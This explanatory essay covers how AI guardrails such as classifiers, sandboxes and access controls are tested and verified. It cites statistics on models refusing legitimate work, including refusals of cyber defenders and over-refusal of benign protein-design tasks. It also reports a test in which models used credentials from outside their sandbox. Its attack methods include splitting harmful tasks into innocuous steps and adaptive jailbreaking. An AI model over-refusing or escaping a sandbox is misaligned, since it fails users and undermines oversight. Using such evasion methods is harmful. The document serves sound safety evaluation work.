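# Guardrail verification reports for AI systems: what adversarial and edge-case testing can and cannot confirm

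## What guardrails are and what a verification report is for

A guardrail is a technical control meant to stop an AI system from producing harmful output or taking harmful actions. Many developers and government bodies call it a safeguard or a mitigation. These harms range from abusive messages to practical help with a biological weapon. Some guardrails are built into the model, and others are part of the software and account rules around it.

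A guardrail verification report states what a guardrail must do, how people tested it, what they found and what claim the results support. Developers use it when deciding whether to release a model. Customers, outside researchers and officials use it to judge whether that decision was sound.

### The main kinds of guardrail

The most familiar guardrail is a refusal trained into the model, as when a chatbot declines to explain how to build a bomb. Developers train the model on requests paired with the refusals they want, then reward the kinds of answer that human or AI raters prefer. According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, such training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. Further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the safety training,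 and rewording the request can be enough to get around it.

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks what the user sends, or what the model is about to send back, and estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. The US company Anthropic used classifiers with Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Anthropic explained at the launch that when the classifiers detect, for instance, a request to exploit a software vulnerability, an older and less capable model answers instead, and the user sees a notice of the switch. Classifiers add cost and delay, so some developers use a cheaper design called a probe, which looks for warning patterns in the model's internal calculations. A person can still get past many classifiers by splitting a harmful project into steps that each look innocent.

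Limits on tools matter once a model can act as well as write. A company might let a coding assistant edit one project's files but give it no internet access or passwords. The usual device is a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment in which the model's actions cannot reach anything important. Testing the sandbox and testing the model inside it are separate jobs, and their results are easy to confuse. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers an Anthropic test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. These figures show how readily each model uses an available escape route, but not how well a properly built sandbox would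 hold.

Access controls determine who may use which capabilities. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the guardrails lifted, and at launch Anthropic offered it only to a small group of vetted cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. A finding about Fable's classifiers does not carry over to Mythos customers, who work without some of them. A test result therefore has to name its deployment configuration, meaning the specific combination of model version, guardrails, user tier, tools and platform offered to users. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists stolen identities as a weakness of identity checks, along with the burden on legitimate users who wish to stay anonymous.

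The last kind, account monitoring, tracks behaviour over time. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, relaying a New York Times story, describes a scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus. The request could have been legitimate. Anthropic closed the accounts involved because the users had got around its geographic restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work, though it could not establish whether they meant harm. Such monitoring needs records, and Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests.

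Developers rarely rely on just one of these controls. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an update from a project led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the common strategy as defence in depth, which means using several imperfect layers so that each can catch what another misses. How much protection the layers add depends on whether they fail independently. If two guardrails each miss one attack in ten and their failures are unrelated, both will miss about one in a hundred. If the same trick defeats both, the second adds almost no protection. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing controls individually, which helps locate a weak component, and together, because components that work well in isolation can behave differently in combination.

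### The two ways a guardrail fails

A guardrail can fail by letting harm through (a false negative) or by blocking legitimate use (a false positive). The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that the guardrail blocks.

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) points out that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. A question about how malware hides itself, for example, may come from a criminal or from a technician trying to remove it. A system that judges only the wording will therefore make both errors, refusing some honest people and helping some dishonest ones. Wybitul proposes tying sensitive categories of output to verified credentials, so that the decision depends on more than the text.

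When a system can judge requests only by their wording, the developer has to choose a cut-off. A typical classifier gives each request a score, and the system blocks everything above the cut-off. Harmful and harmless requests overlap in their scores, so a lower cut-off catches more of both. For example, suppose a hypothetical service handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will block about 10,000 legitimate requests a day. If the developer lowers the cut-off so that the classifier catches 99, and the false positive rate rises to 3%, the service will block four more harmful requests and about 20,000 more legitimate ones each day.

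Anthropic made this trade openly. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably benign requests that its classifiers block on purpose, so that a request must look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The classifiers stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but some of the requests they caught were plainly harmless. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that one of its journalists typed "What is protein?" and got the weaker model.

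Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its guardrails so that it identified software vulnerabilities. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government responded to their report by placing export controls on the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

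Guardrails can considerably hinder people whose legitimate requests they refuse. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) analysed 2,390 real exchanges from a US collegiate competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, so every refusal was a false positive. Outright refusals made up 12.2% of all exchanges and 43.8% of those about system hardening, the work of closing off weaknesses before someone exploits them. Vocabulary was the strongest predictor of refusal, which was 2.72 times as likely when the request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". The effect held even when the students stated that they were defenders, though there is reason not to trust such statements, since an attacker can make them too.

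Moving the cut-off exchanges one error for the other, but a classifier that better separates harmful from legitimate requests can reduce false positives without letting more harm through. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules it uses to train its biology classifier, describing benign uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85% as a result. In November, the company recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor and stated that the guardrails were as robust as before. Block counts are hard to interpret, though, because they include both correct and mistaken blocks. To show that a guardrail has improved, a developer needs the false positive rate on requests known to be legitimate and new evidence about the harmful requests that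 get through.

### The vocabulary of attack

People who test guardrails borrow much of their language from computer security. A red team is a group of people or programs assigned to attack a system to find its failures. A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past a model's guardrails. Many jailbreaks unlock only one behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that gets the model to comply with most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as cyberattacks. Developers fear universal jailbreaks most because the attacker does not have to start again with each new question.

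In a static test, the tester fixes the prompts in advance and does not adapt them to the guardrail's responses. One of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 a series of single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some plain and some using one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The model complied with none. A static test is easy to repeat and lets testers compare models, but it provides little evidence of how a guardrail would hold up against an attacker who learns from failed attempts and changes approach.

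An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the guardrail's behaviour. Anthropic ran an automated red team against Fable 5 that worked at short offensive tasks for up to 400 turns, restarting or rewinding the conversation whenever the classifiers blocked it. This is closer to what a determined person would do, but the results are harder to summarise because they depend on the attacker's skill and patience as well as on the guardrail. By the time Anthropic launched the model, an external bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. However, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had made progress towards one in a brief initial session.

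### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a product meets its written requirements, from validation, which checks whether those requirements were right for the job. The US standards agency NIST defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a product fulfils specified requirements; for validation, the requirements are those of a specific intended use. In SEBoK, an online reference for systems engineers, *Verification (glossary)* gives the shorter definition "The system was built right", and *Validation (glossary)* gives "The right system was built". NASA notes that the two processes may look much alike in practice although their objectives are fundamentally different.

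Suppose a company requires its classifier to block at least 99% of a set of 2,000 dangerous chemistry questions in English. The classifier blocks 1,990 of them, or 99.5%, so the company has verified that it meets the requirement. But if the people the company worries about write in other languages, or ask about pathogens instead of chemicals, the requirement was a poor one and the classifier may protect nobody. More testing on the same 2,000 questions would not reveal this problem.

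The Amazon bypass illustrates the distinction between verification and validation. Anthropic meant its classifiers to block requests to find vulnerabilities, and the researchers got such a request through, so the guardrail failed verification. Anthropic's defence concerned validation. Its staff found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model they tried could reproduce the one piece of exploit code. On that reading, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new, and the blocked task was inside the safety margin. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its argument is of the right kind because it addresses what the guardrail is for.

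AI documents often use "verification" and "validation" loosely. The Frontier Model Forum writes that developers carry out assessments to "verify" whether their measures achieve the intended reduction in risk, which is strictly validation. Standards bodies are not entirely consistent either. One definition of validation collected by NIST is about satisfying "specified requirements", which would serve equally well for verification. A reader is safer ignoring the label and checking what the testers compared the guardrail with.

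### Who writes these reports and who relies on them

Developers write most verification reports, since they have the fullest access to the system and must decide whether to release it. Companies that build products on someone else's model mainly read these reports, but they may have to write their own. A firm that connects a model to its customer database or adds a filter has created a new deployment configuration, and the developer's results may not hold there. Outside testers supply some of the evidence and check the rest. The UK institute and two other organisations, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release.

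Governments act on this evidence, sometimes quickly. The June export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for all users because the company could not check users' nationality in real time, and access returned only on 1 July. During the suspension, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new guardrails. Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that regulators have begun to treat developers' safety evaluations as the main empirical basis for oversight.

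This material has no standard format. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* comes with a template meant to encourage standardisation, and some developers have begun to experiment with structured documents modelled on those of other industries. More often, readers have to piece the case together from several documents. For Fable 5, Anthropic described the guardrails in the system card (the long document of test results that accompanies a new model) and a separate risk report, and gave further figures in the launch announcement.

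A verification report usually includes a statement such as "the model gave 0 harmful outputs in response to 520 attack prompts." I use 520 here because it is the size of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests that researchers often use. A test that records no failures is called a clean result, and Kaur calculates that its value depends heavily on how rare the harm is. The statement also doesn't specify who wrote the prompts, whether anyone revised them after a refusal, what the scorers counted as harmful, or which configuration was tested. Without those details, it is unclear what the developer has confirmed.

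## Stating what the guardrail must do before testing it

A clean test result means little until the developer has stated what the guardrail must achieve. This requirement should be specific enough that two people looking at the same results would agree on whether the guardrail met it.

Guardrail requirements usually start as policy. Companies publish usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do, and safety frameworks, which explain how the company plans to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks of twelve companies and notes that new legislation increasingly builds such documents into reporting requirements. Regulators can now see loose wording that once mattered mainly inside the company.

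The AI Security Institute gives the example of a policy that reads "users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks". The matching requirement is that the safeguards must prevent users from doing so. This rewording moves the duty from the customer to the developer. A customer who attempts an attack breaks the policy, but the guardrail fails its requirement only if the attempt succeeds. The Institute recommends also stating which attackers the developer has in mind and what the developer is assuming. A tester would still need to know what counts as an attack and how many failures are too many.

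### The parts of a testable requirement

The behaviour to prevent should be something a scorer can observe. "Malicious" describes an intention, which rarely shows in a transcript. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an automated attack test that avoids this problem. Each task has a concrete goal, such as encrypting the files in a victim's directory, and a program checks whether the attacker reached it.

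A requirement also has to specify whether it covers single answers or whole projects. Trajectory Labs, a contractor that attacked Fable 5.1's guardrails, reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that one consisted of finding and patching a vulnerability, which its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that were each permissible. Six of those sessions produced no working exploit (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability). The other four did, but a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Judged request by request, the guardrail did what Anthropic designed it to do. A requirement that no attacker should end up with a working exploit would also have needed a rule about how much of the work Fable had to contribute.

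In a guardrail requirement, the actor matters as much as the behaviour. A curious student with a free account and one evening is a different problem from a criminal group with money, months and several false identities. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Fable 5's guardrails blocked every offensive task in tests where nobody tried to evade them. When Anthropic's automated red team tried to evade them, it succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8. The guardrails would therefore have met a requirement to block 99% of offensive tasks only when nobody was trying to evade them. Anthropic added that most of the tasks were simple, and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones.

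The deployment configuration can make a similar difference. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 single harmful requests in seven languages, without the extra classifiers it runs in production. The model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time through the API, the interface for software developers, and 99.53% of the time on the consumer site claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own standing instructions. The failure rate was about eleven times as high on the API, so the model would have met a 98% requirement on claude.ai but not on the API.

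Assumptions are conditions that testers accept without testing. A developer might assume that nobody has stolen the model, or that a banned user cannot easily open another account. Assumptions need to be written down because a test result can stop being valid when one of them turns out to be false, even though the guardrail has not changed.

No standard exists for the tolerated failure rate. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. Each developer therefore has to choose a rate and justify it. If attackers mount 1,000 serious attempts a year, a tolerated rate of 5% allows about 50 successes. A company might accept that for abusive messages, but hardly for help with a biological weapon. The requirement should also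 limit the false positive rate, since a guardrail that blocks everything would meet any limit on harmful output.

The last part is what will happen if the guardrail fails the test. In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described companies setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific mitigations at each one, and being prepared to pause if those mitigations were not in place. For a guardrail, a failed test might mean delaying the release or offering the model only to vetted customers. If nobody decides this beforehand, the people who most want to release the model will be arguing about what a failure means after the test has already failed.

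### The Institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute's five-step process for evaluating safeguards against misuse starts with writing the requirements. The developer then lists the safeguards it will use to meet them, which the Institute divides into system, access and maintenance safeguards. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, keep dangerous people off the system. Maintenance safeguards, such as a bounty programme that brings in new jailbreaks for the developer to fix, keep the protection effective over time. The scheme does not cover security against theft of the model.

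The division is useful because each group needs its own requirement. Testers who attack a classifier normally start with a working account, so their results apply to attackers who already have access and don't show how hard it is to get access. To cover access, the developer might require its identity checks to catch a minimum share of forged documents. A maintenance requirement could set the number of days allowed for fixing a confirmed jailbreak. A developer that writes requirements only for its classifiers may depend on identity checks that nobody has tested.

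In the third step, the developer gathers evidence that the safeguards are good enough. The evidence can come from red teams attacking single components or the whole system, static tests on existing datasets, and automated attacks. The Institute wants third parties either to collect some of this evidence or to assess what the developer has collected. In the fourth step, the developer plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear after release.

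Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to meet them. The Institute sees value in showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version without sensitive details. The decision depends heavily on how well the developer did the first step. If the developer never set a tolerated failure rate, the people deciding have nothing to compare the evidence with, and they end up calling it sufficient when they feel comfortable with it.

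### The specification for Fable 5's cyber classifiers

In early July 2026, as it restored access to Fable 5 after a suspension, Anthropic published an account of what the model's cyber classifiers should and should not block. It lists about forty activities, most sorted into four categories. Two categories cover dual-use work, which helps both attackers and defenders. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) explains that an activity's category helps determine whether the system allows, monitors or blocks a request.

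| Category | Examples | Intended treatment | What a tester still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, data-destroying programs, log tampering | Block all | A clear line between overlapping items |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, "high-uplift" vulnerability finding | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users | A definition of "high-uplift" |
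| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but still block a large fraction | An expected range for the block rate |
| Benign | Debugging, patch management, log analysis | Allow, apart from some blocks in the safety margin | A maximum false positive rate |

The prohibited category comes closest to being testable as written. A tester can prepare requests for each listed item and see whether the classifiers block them. Because Anthropic intends to block all such requests, a single one that gets through shows a failure. Some requests are still hard to classify. Debugging malware is prohibited, but reverse engineering it (taking a malicious program apart to learn how it works) is benign. An analyst who asks for help stepping through a captured virus could be doing either. Two testers might classify the request differently and report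 different failure rates for the same guardrail. Writing down a few examples of prohibited and benign requests would settle many of these cases.

High-risk dual-use work includes penetration testing, in which a security professional attacks a client's systems with permission. Anthropic acknowledges that this work is distinguished from crime by who does it and under what authorisation. The classifiers cannot reliably check either, so Anthropic decided to block the whole category on Fable 5 for now. The block is hard on professionals, but it makes the requirement much easier to test because the tester does not have to establish whether the person asking has permission.

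"High-uplift" vulnerability finding is more difficult. Anthropic defines it as finding vulnerabilities "that are not easily found by other widely available models". To apply this definition, a tester would have to know which models count as widely available and how many attempts count as easy. Which vulnerabilities qualify also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A model that could find the flaw before it became public in December 2021 would have helped an attacker greatly, whereas today every scanner detects it. A user who asks the model to look for bugs in code also sends the same request whether the bugs are obvious or obscure, so the classifier may have to act before anyone knows which category applies.

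One way to sharpen the boundary would be to count a vulnerability as high-uplift if none of three named models finds it in ten attempts each, using the same code and tools, on the date of the test. Anthropic later drew a different line in its September system card, which allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code (the text programmers write) but not in compiled binaries (the machine-readable files companies ship to customers). A tester can usually tell the two apart at a glance. Anthropic's reasoning is that attackers more often have to work from binaries because they lack the source code.

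This boundary is easier to verify but only approximates the harm Anthropic wants to prevent. Attackers can read the source code of any open-source program, and Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to examine a binary. A guardrail could follow the new rule perfectly and still let through a search that produces a dangerous discovery. Determining whether the rule is a good substitute for "high-uplift" requires validation.

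For low-risk dual use, Anthropic expects to allow many prompts while still blocking "a large fraction". A block rate of either 30% or 70% would fit that description. The classifiers are not intended to block benign requests, but Anthropic attributes any such blocks to the safety margin. A tester who finds that the system refuses a routine debugging request therefore cannot tell whether the refusal is a defect or an acceptable effect of the safety margin. Testers could tell if there were a maximum false positive rate for each benign activity.

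The size of the margin also affects how seriously people take a bypass. Anthropic may well be right that the Amazon researchers' technique reached only into the margin. But the company published the detailed categories after the bypass, so outsiders cannot use them to check where the line was before it. A developer that leaves its margin undefined can explain away refusals of honest users as caution and successful bypasses as harmless.

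Anthropic also lists topics that these classifiers do not cover, including scams without a cyber element and cheating in games. This list keeps testers from recording a failure when a classifier does not flag content outside its scope. Separate classifiers cover some of these topics and would need their own requirements.

The company warns that the classifiers may change, so a requirement needs a version number and a date. The question "What is protein?" set off Fable 5's filters in June but got a normal answer by the time Understanding AI published its article about them. A tester who repeated the question then would have recorded a different result, even though neither result was wrong.

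### Rewriting a weak claim

The claim "the model refuses cyberattack requests" specifies no configuration, attacker or failure rate, and "cyberattack requests" could mean anything from writing ransomware to explaining a famous hack. Even "refuses" may be inaccurate, because a guardrail can work by handing the request to a weaker model, as Fable 5's usually does, without the main model refusing anything.

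A company could replace the claim with something like this, in which the figures are only illustrative:

> Assistant 3.2 with classifier version 14, as offered to general users through the API, must prevent outside attackers from obtaining working ransomware in at least 95% of attack campaigns. Each attacker is a security professional with one paid account, $2,000 and 40 hours, who may use any published jailbreak and revise it freely. We assume attackers have no inside help and have not stolen the model. A campaign succeeds if code written by the assistant encrypts the files on a test machine. The guardrail passes if none of 60 independent campaigns succeeds. If any does, we will not release this configuration until we have changed the guardrail and run 60 new campaigns.

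The pass mark is stricter than the tolerated rate because a poor guardrail can do well in a small sample. If a guardrail's true failure rate were exactly 5%, its chance of withstanding 60 campaigns in a row would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or a little under 5%. A guardrail at the limit would therefore rarely pass. The test would take up to 2,400 hours of skilled work, compared with about 1,000 in Fable 5's bounty programme before launch.

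The new claim is also much narrower than the old one. It covers ransomware but not stolen data, sabotage or anything else on Anthropic's prohibited list, each of which would need its own requirement or have to be included in a wider set of tasks. A companion requirement might be that the classifiers block no more than 2% of a sample of debugging, patching and log-analysis requests. A company that cannot afford all this testing can make a smaller claim, for example about less skilled attackers with only five hours each.

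### Fixing the criteria before seeing the results

A requirement offers little protection if the developer can change it after seeing the results. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes personalised content, describes how researchers who get an unfavourable result may keep changing the system, the data, the scoring or the rules for excluding cases until the result improves. This can happen without any dishonesty, because each change may have a respectable reason.

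Retesting after each failure can greatly raise a guardrail's chance of passing. A guardrail that fails in 2% of attempts has about a 13% chance of passing a test that requires 100 attempts with no failures. If the team makes a trivial adjustment after each failed test and tries again with 100 new attempts, up to five tests in all, the chance of at least one clean result is about 51%, even if the adjustments achieve nothing. If the report mentions only the last test, readers can't tell that the team was simply lucky.

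Reusing the same prompts creates a different problem, because the developer can fix those prompts and leave similar ones working. *Aegix Pulse* treated every case already examined as diagnostic material. Its rules did not allow researchers who had seen the formal dataset to tune a later version on it and then present the dataset as independent evidence. By that standard, the 99% block rate that Anthropic reported for the Amazon technique is good evidence that the repair worked, but much weaker evidence about other techniques, because Anthropic trained the new classifier to target that one.

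Testers also need a stopping rule, which determines when the test ends. Suppose the guardrail may fail on at most 1% of attempts, and it fails on two of the first 100. A tester who is free to continue could run another 200, see no more failures, and stop at 0.67%. If there had been a third failure, the tester could have continued for longer. Setting the number of attempts or hours in advance removes this freedom. Stopping early after a severe failure does little harm if the plan then counts the test as failed, because the tester gains nothing by stopping.

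Researchers in medicine and psychology deal with these problems by preregistering their studies, which means recording the plan before collecting the results. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) says that a plan for an AI system should cover which outcomes to measure and how to sample cases, label them and analyse the data. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". He tested six models on four safety benchmarks and used an AI judge to score the answers. Using keywords to identify refusals instead would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings. A developer who could try both methods before choosing one could pick whichever gave the preferred result.

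A test plan can include the wording of the conclusion. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), a machine-learning study, archived its thresholds and test sets before measuring anything, along with a sentence to use for each possible outcome. None of the three first-stage criteria was met, and the study reported the failures and used them to design the next stage. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), which examines when an AI model can safely stop reasoning early, likewise promised not to relax its criteria. No stopping rule met the most cautious criterion, and the paper reported that as a finding.

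Both groups recorded a hash of their files, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone edits them. A hash lets others confirm that a file is the original, but only if they can trust the date and the copy of the hash. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* discloses that its hash was kept in the researchers' own repository instead of being deposited with a third party. For a verification report, where the developer has money at stake, it would be safer to lodge the hash with an outside tester or a public registry before testing starts.

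Plans sometimes turn out to be wrong, and it would be foolish to keep a bad criterion. Gringras found that the questions he had registered as a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not measure a safety property. He added a suitable benchmark in a public addendum and kept the original questions as a comparison. Anthropic changed its automated attack test before using it on Fable 5.1, dropping two tasks that no longer worked, adding seven and upgrading the grader. It listed the changes and also ran the new version on three earlier models, so that readers could compare results from the same test.

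A fixed plan can allow for adaptive attacks because it does not need to prescribe them. It can set the attackers' time and resources, what counts as a successful attack and how the developer will respond to one, and leave everything else to the red team, which has to be free to follow whatever weakness it finds.

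## Testing ordinary use, edge cases and stress conditions

Once the developer has fixed the requirement, testers need to try more than attacks, because most users are not attackers and a guardrail can fail them, or stop working, without an attack. Checking for these failures takes three test sets: a sample of ordinary traffic, requests close to the limits of the policy, and runs under stress, such as very long conversations or a classifier that has stopped responding. The report should give separate results for each set, because an overall average would depend mostly on how many cases of each kind the testers included.

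### Ordinary traffic

The best source of ordinary requests is the service's own logs. Testers draw a random sample from a stated period and deployment configuration, remove personal details, and keep the earlier messages in each conversation, because a request like "how long does it take?" can't be judged without them. People who know the policy then label each request as allowed or forbidden before seeing how the guardrail responded. A few heavy users can dominate the sample, so it may help to take only one conversation from each account. A new product has no logs, so its developer has to use traffic from an earlier model or a trial group and say so in the report.

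Public collections of harmful prompts are a poor substitute for real user queries. Kaur compared two of the best known, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from a public archive of chatbot conversations, using one measure of similarity in wording and another of similarity in meaning. Prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.18 and 0.19 for similarity to one another, more than three times their scores of 0.057 and 0.055 for similarity to the real queries. A guardrail's results on AdvBench are therefore weak evidence of how it handles ordinary queries.

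Kaur acknowledges that the archive is a sample of ordinary use, so the scores measure distance from ordinary traffic, not from real attacks. Attack prompts should look unlike everyday questions, so a collection that is far from ordinary traffic may still be close to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic, so people outside the companies can't easily check how close it is.

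Testers use the ordinary sample mainly to measure the false positive rate. Even a low rate can make most blocks wrong when harmful requests are rare. In the earlier hypothetical service, 100 of the 1,000,000 daily requests are harmful, and the classifier detects 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It stops 95 harmful requests, misses 5 and blocks 9,999 legitimate ones, so only 95 of its 10,094 blocks, or 0.94%, are correct.

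On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the same classifier would block 950 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones, so 99% of its blocks would be correct. This percentage is higher than in real use only because harmful requests are far more common in the test set. For half of the blocks in the real service to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one legitimate request in roughly 10,500.

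Ordinary traffic is much less useful for measuring what the guardrail misses. A random sample of 10,000 requests from this service would contain one harmful request on average. Staff who read the requests the classifier allowed would find one miss in about every 198,000. To estimate the miss rate, testers have to collect or write harmful requests.

The harm from a false positive also depends on what happens next. Fable 5 switches to an older model, and the blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the practical alternative was to use the older model for everything. A blocked user of another product may get no answer at all. A report that gives only the block rate omits what users get after a block.

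### Requests close to the policy line

A guardrail can handle ordinary traffic and obviously harmful requests well but make poor decisions on requests in between. To check for this, testers can take a request that the policy forbids and change as little as possible until the policy allows it. For example, "write a message that will persuade my grandmother to share her bank password" becomes "write a message that will persuade my grandmother never to share her bank password". A guardrail that blocks both is probably reacting to the topic, and one that allows both has missed the difference that matters. Testers should count the pairs in which the guardrail blocks the forbidden request and allows the permitted one.

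The pairs also need to cover the policy evenly. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) offers a simple plan that covers ten sensitive topics, such as fraud and weapons, at five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Of the 300 basic requests, 100 are at the borderline level, where decisions are hardest. Each request comes with two paraphrases. A grid like this makes it easy to see when a test set has forty questions about hacking and none about fraud.

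*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three matched versions with different targets. The benign version concerns a human protein, and the borderline version concerns a protein from a serious pathogen, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. In the dual-use version, the target is a toxin or comes from a tightly controlled pathogen. The researchers gave the prompts to 19 models, five times each, and added 15 control prompts that any model should refuse. The table shows refusal rates for seven of the models.

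| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

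Kimi refused almost everything, so its high refusal rate on dangerous targets is weak evidence that it can recognise danger. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, refusals of benign tasks more than doubled while refusals of dual-use tasks stayed at 100%, which made the newer model less useful for no measurable gain on this test. Gemini and Mistral both look permissive in the first three columns, but Gemini refused nearly all of the clearly harmful control prompts, while Mistral refused almost none.

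Weidener and colleagues scored each model by subtracting its benign refusal rate from its dual-use refusal rate. Grok scored highest at 0.79, and Gemini scored 0.13. This score treats refusing a dual-use task as correct, although those prompts kept a legitimate research purpose. If the control prompts replaced the dual-use tasks, Grok would score 0.97 and Gemini 0.92. Whether Gemini is badly calibrated or nearly as good as Grok therefore depends on whether the policy prohibits the dual-use tasks.

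Testers also need to check that a public test set is still difficult enough. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public collections. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older set of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous. They refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in the newer FalseReject, which are also harmless. A developer could truthfully report almost no over-refusal on XSTest while its model refused a large share of FalseReject.

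For some requests, neither a refusal nor full compliance is the right answer. In November 2026 Anthropic published advice on safety tests that used suicide and self-harm as an example. A model that refuses every question on the subject would do well on a test of refusals, but Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as saying that "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure" when someone is in crisis. Test cases like this need a description of a good response as well as a label. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* also asks outside researchers to measure both harm and over-refusal as failures.

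### Varying the conditions

Changing one factor at a time shows which factors affect a guardrail's response. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused to produce something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic. The model never refused the new version in four attempts in 263 of those cases, compared with about 29 expected by chance. In a separate test on Claude Haiku 4.5, Jordan changed only who would benefit from the request. The model refused 74.8% of the time when the purpose was to help others and 76.5% when it was self-serving, a difference chance could easily explain. The two tests suggest that what the user asked for mattered far more than the stated motive, at least for that model.

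Some failures appear only when two conditions coincide. Suppose a tester wants to vary the language, the file format, the length of the conversation, the interface and the user's stated occupation, with four options for each. Running the request set under every combination would take 1,024 runs (4^5). Changing one condition at a time takes only 16, the standard setup plus 15 variations, but it would never combine Swahili with a spreadsheet, for example, if the standard setup used neither. Pairwise testing also takes 16 runs in this case, and it arranges them so that every option appears at least once with every option of the other conditions.

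Pairwise results are harder to interpret because a failed run has several unusual features at once. Testers can use pairwise runs to find failures, then change one factor at a time to locate the cause. Pairwise runs will still miss failures that need three particular conditions together, so it is sensible to add any larger combinations that are common in real use.

Reports should give the results for each condition separately. In the seven-language test of Fable 5.1, the model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time through the API. If each language had the same number of requests, that average could come from perfect results in six languages and a 37% failure rate in the seventh. Fluent speakers should also check the translations, since a garbled request may get a harmless answer only because the model did not understand it.

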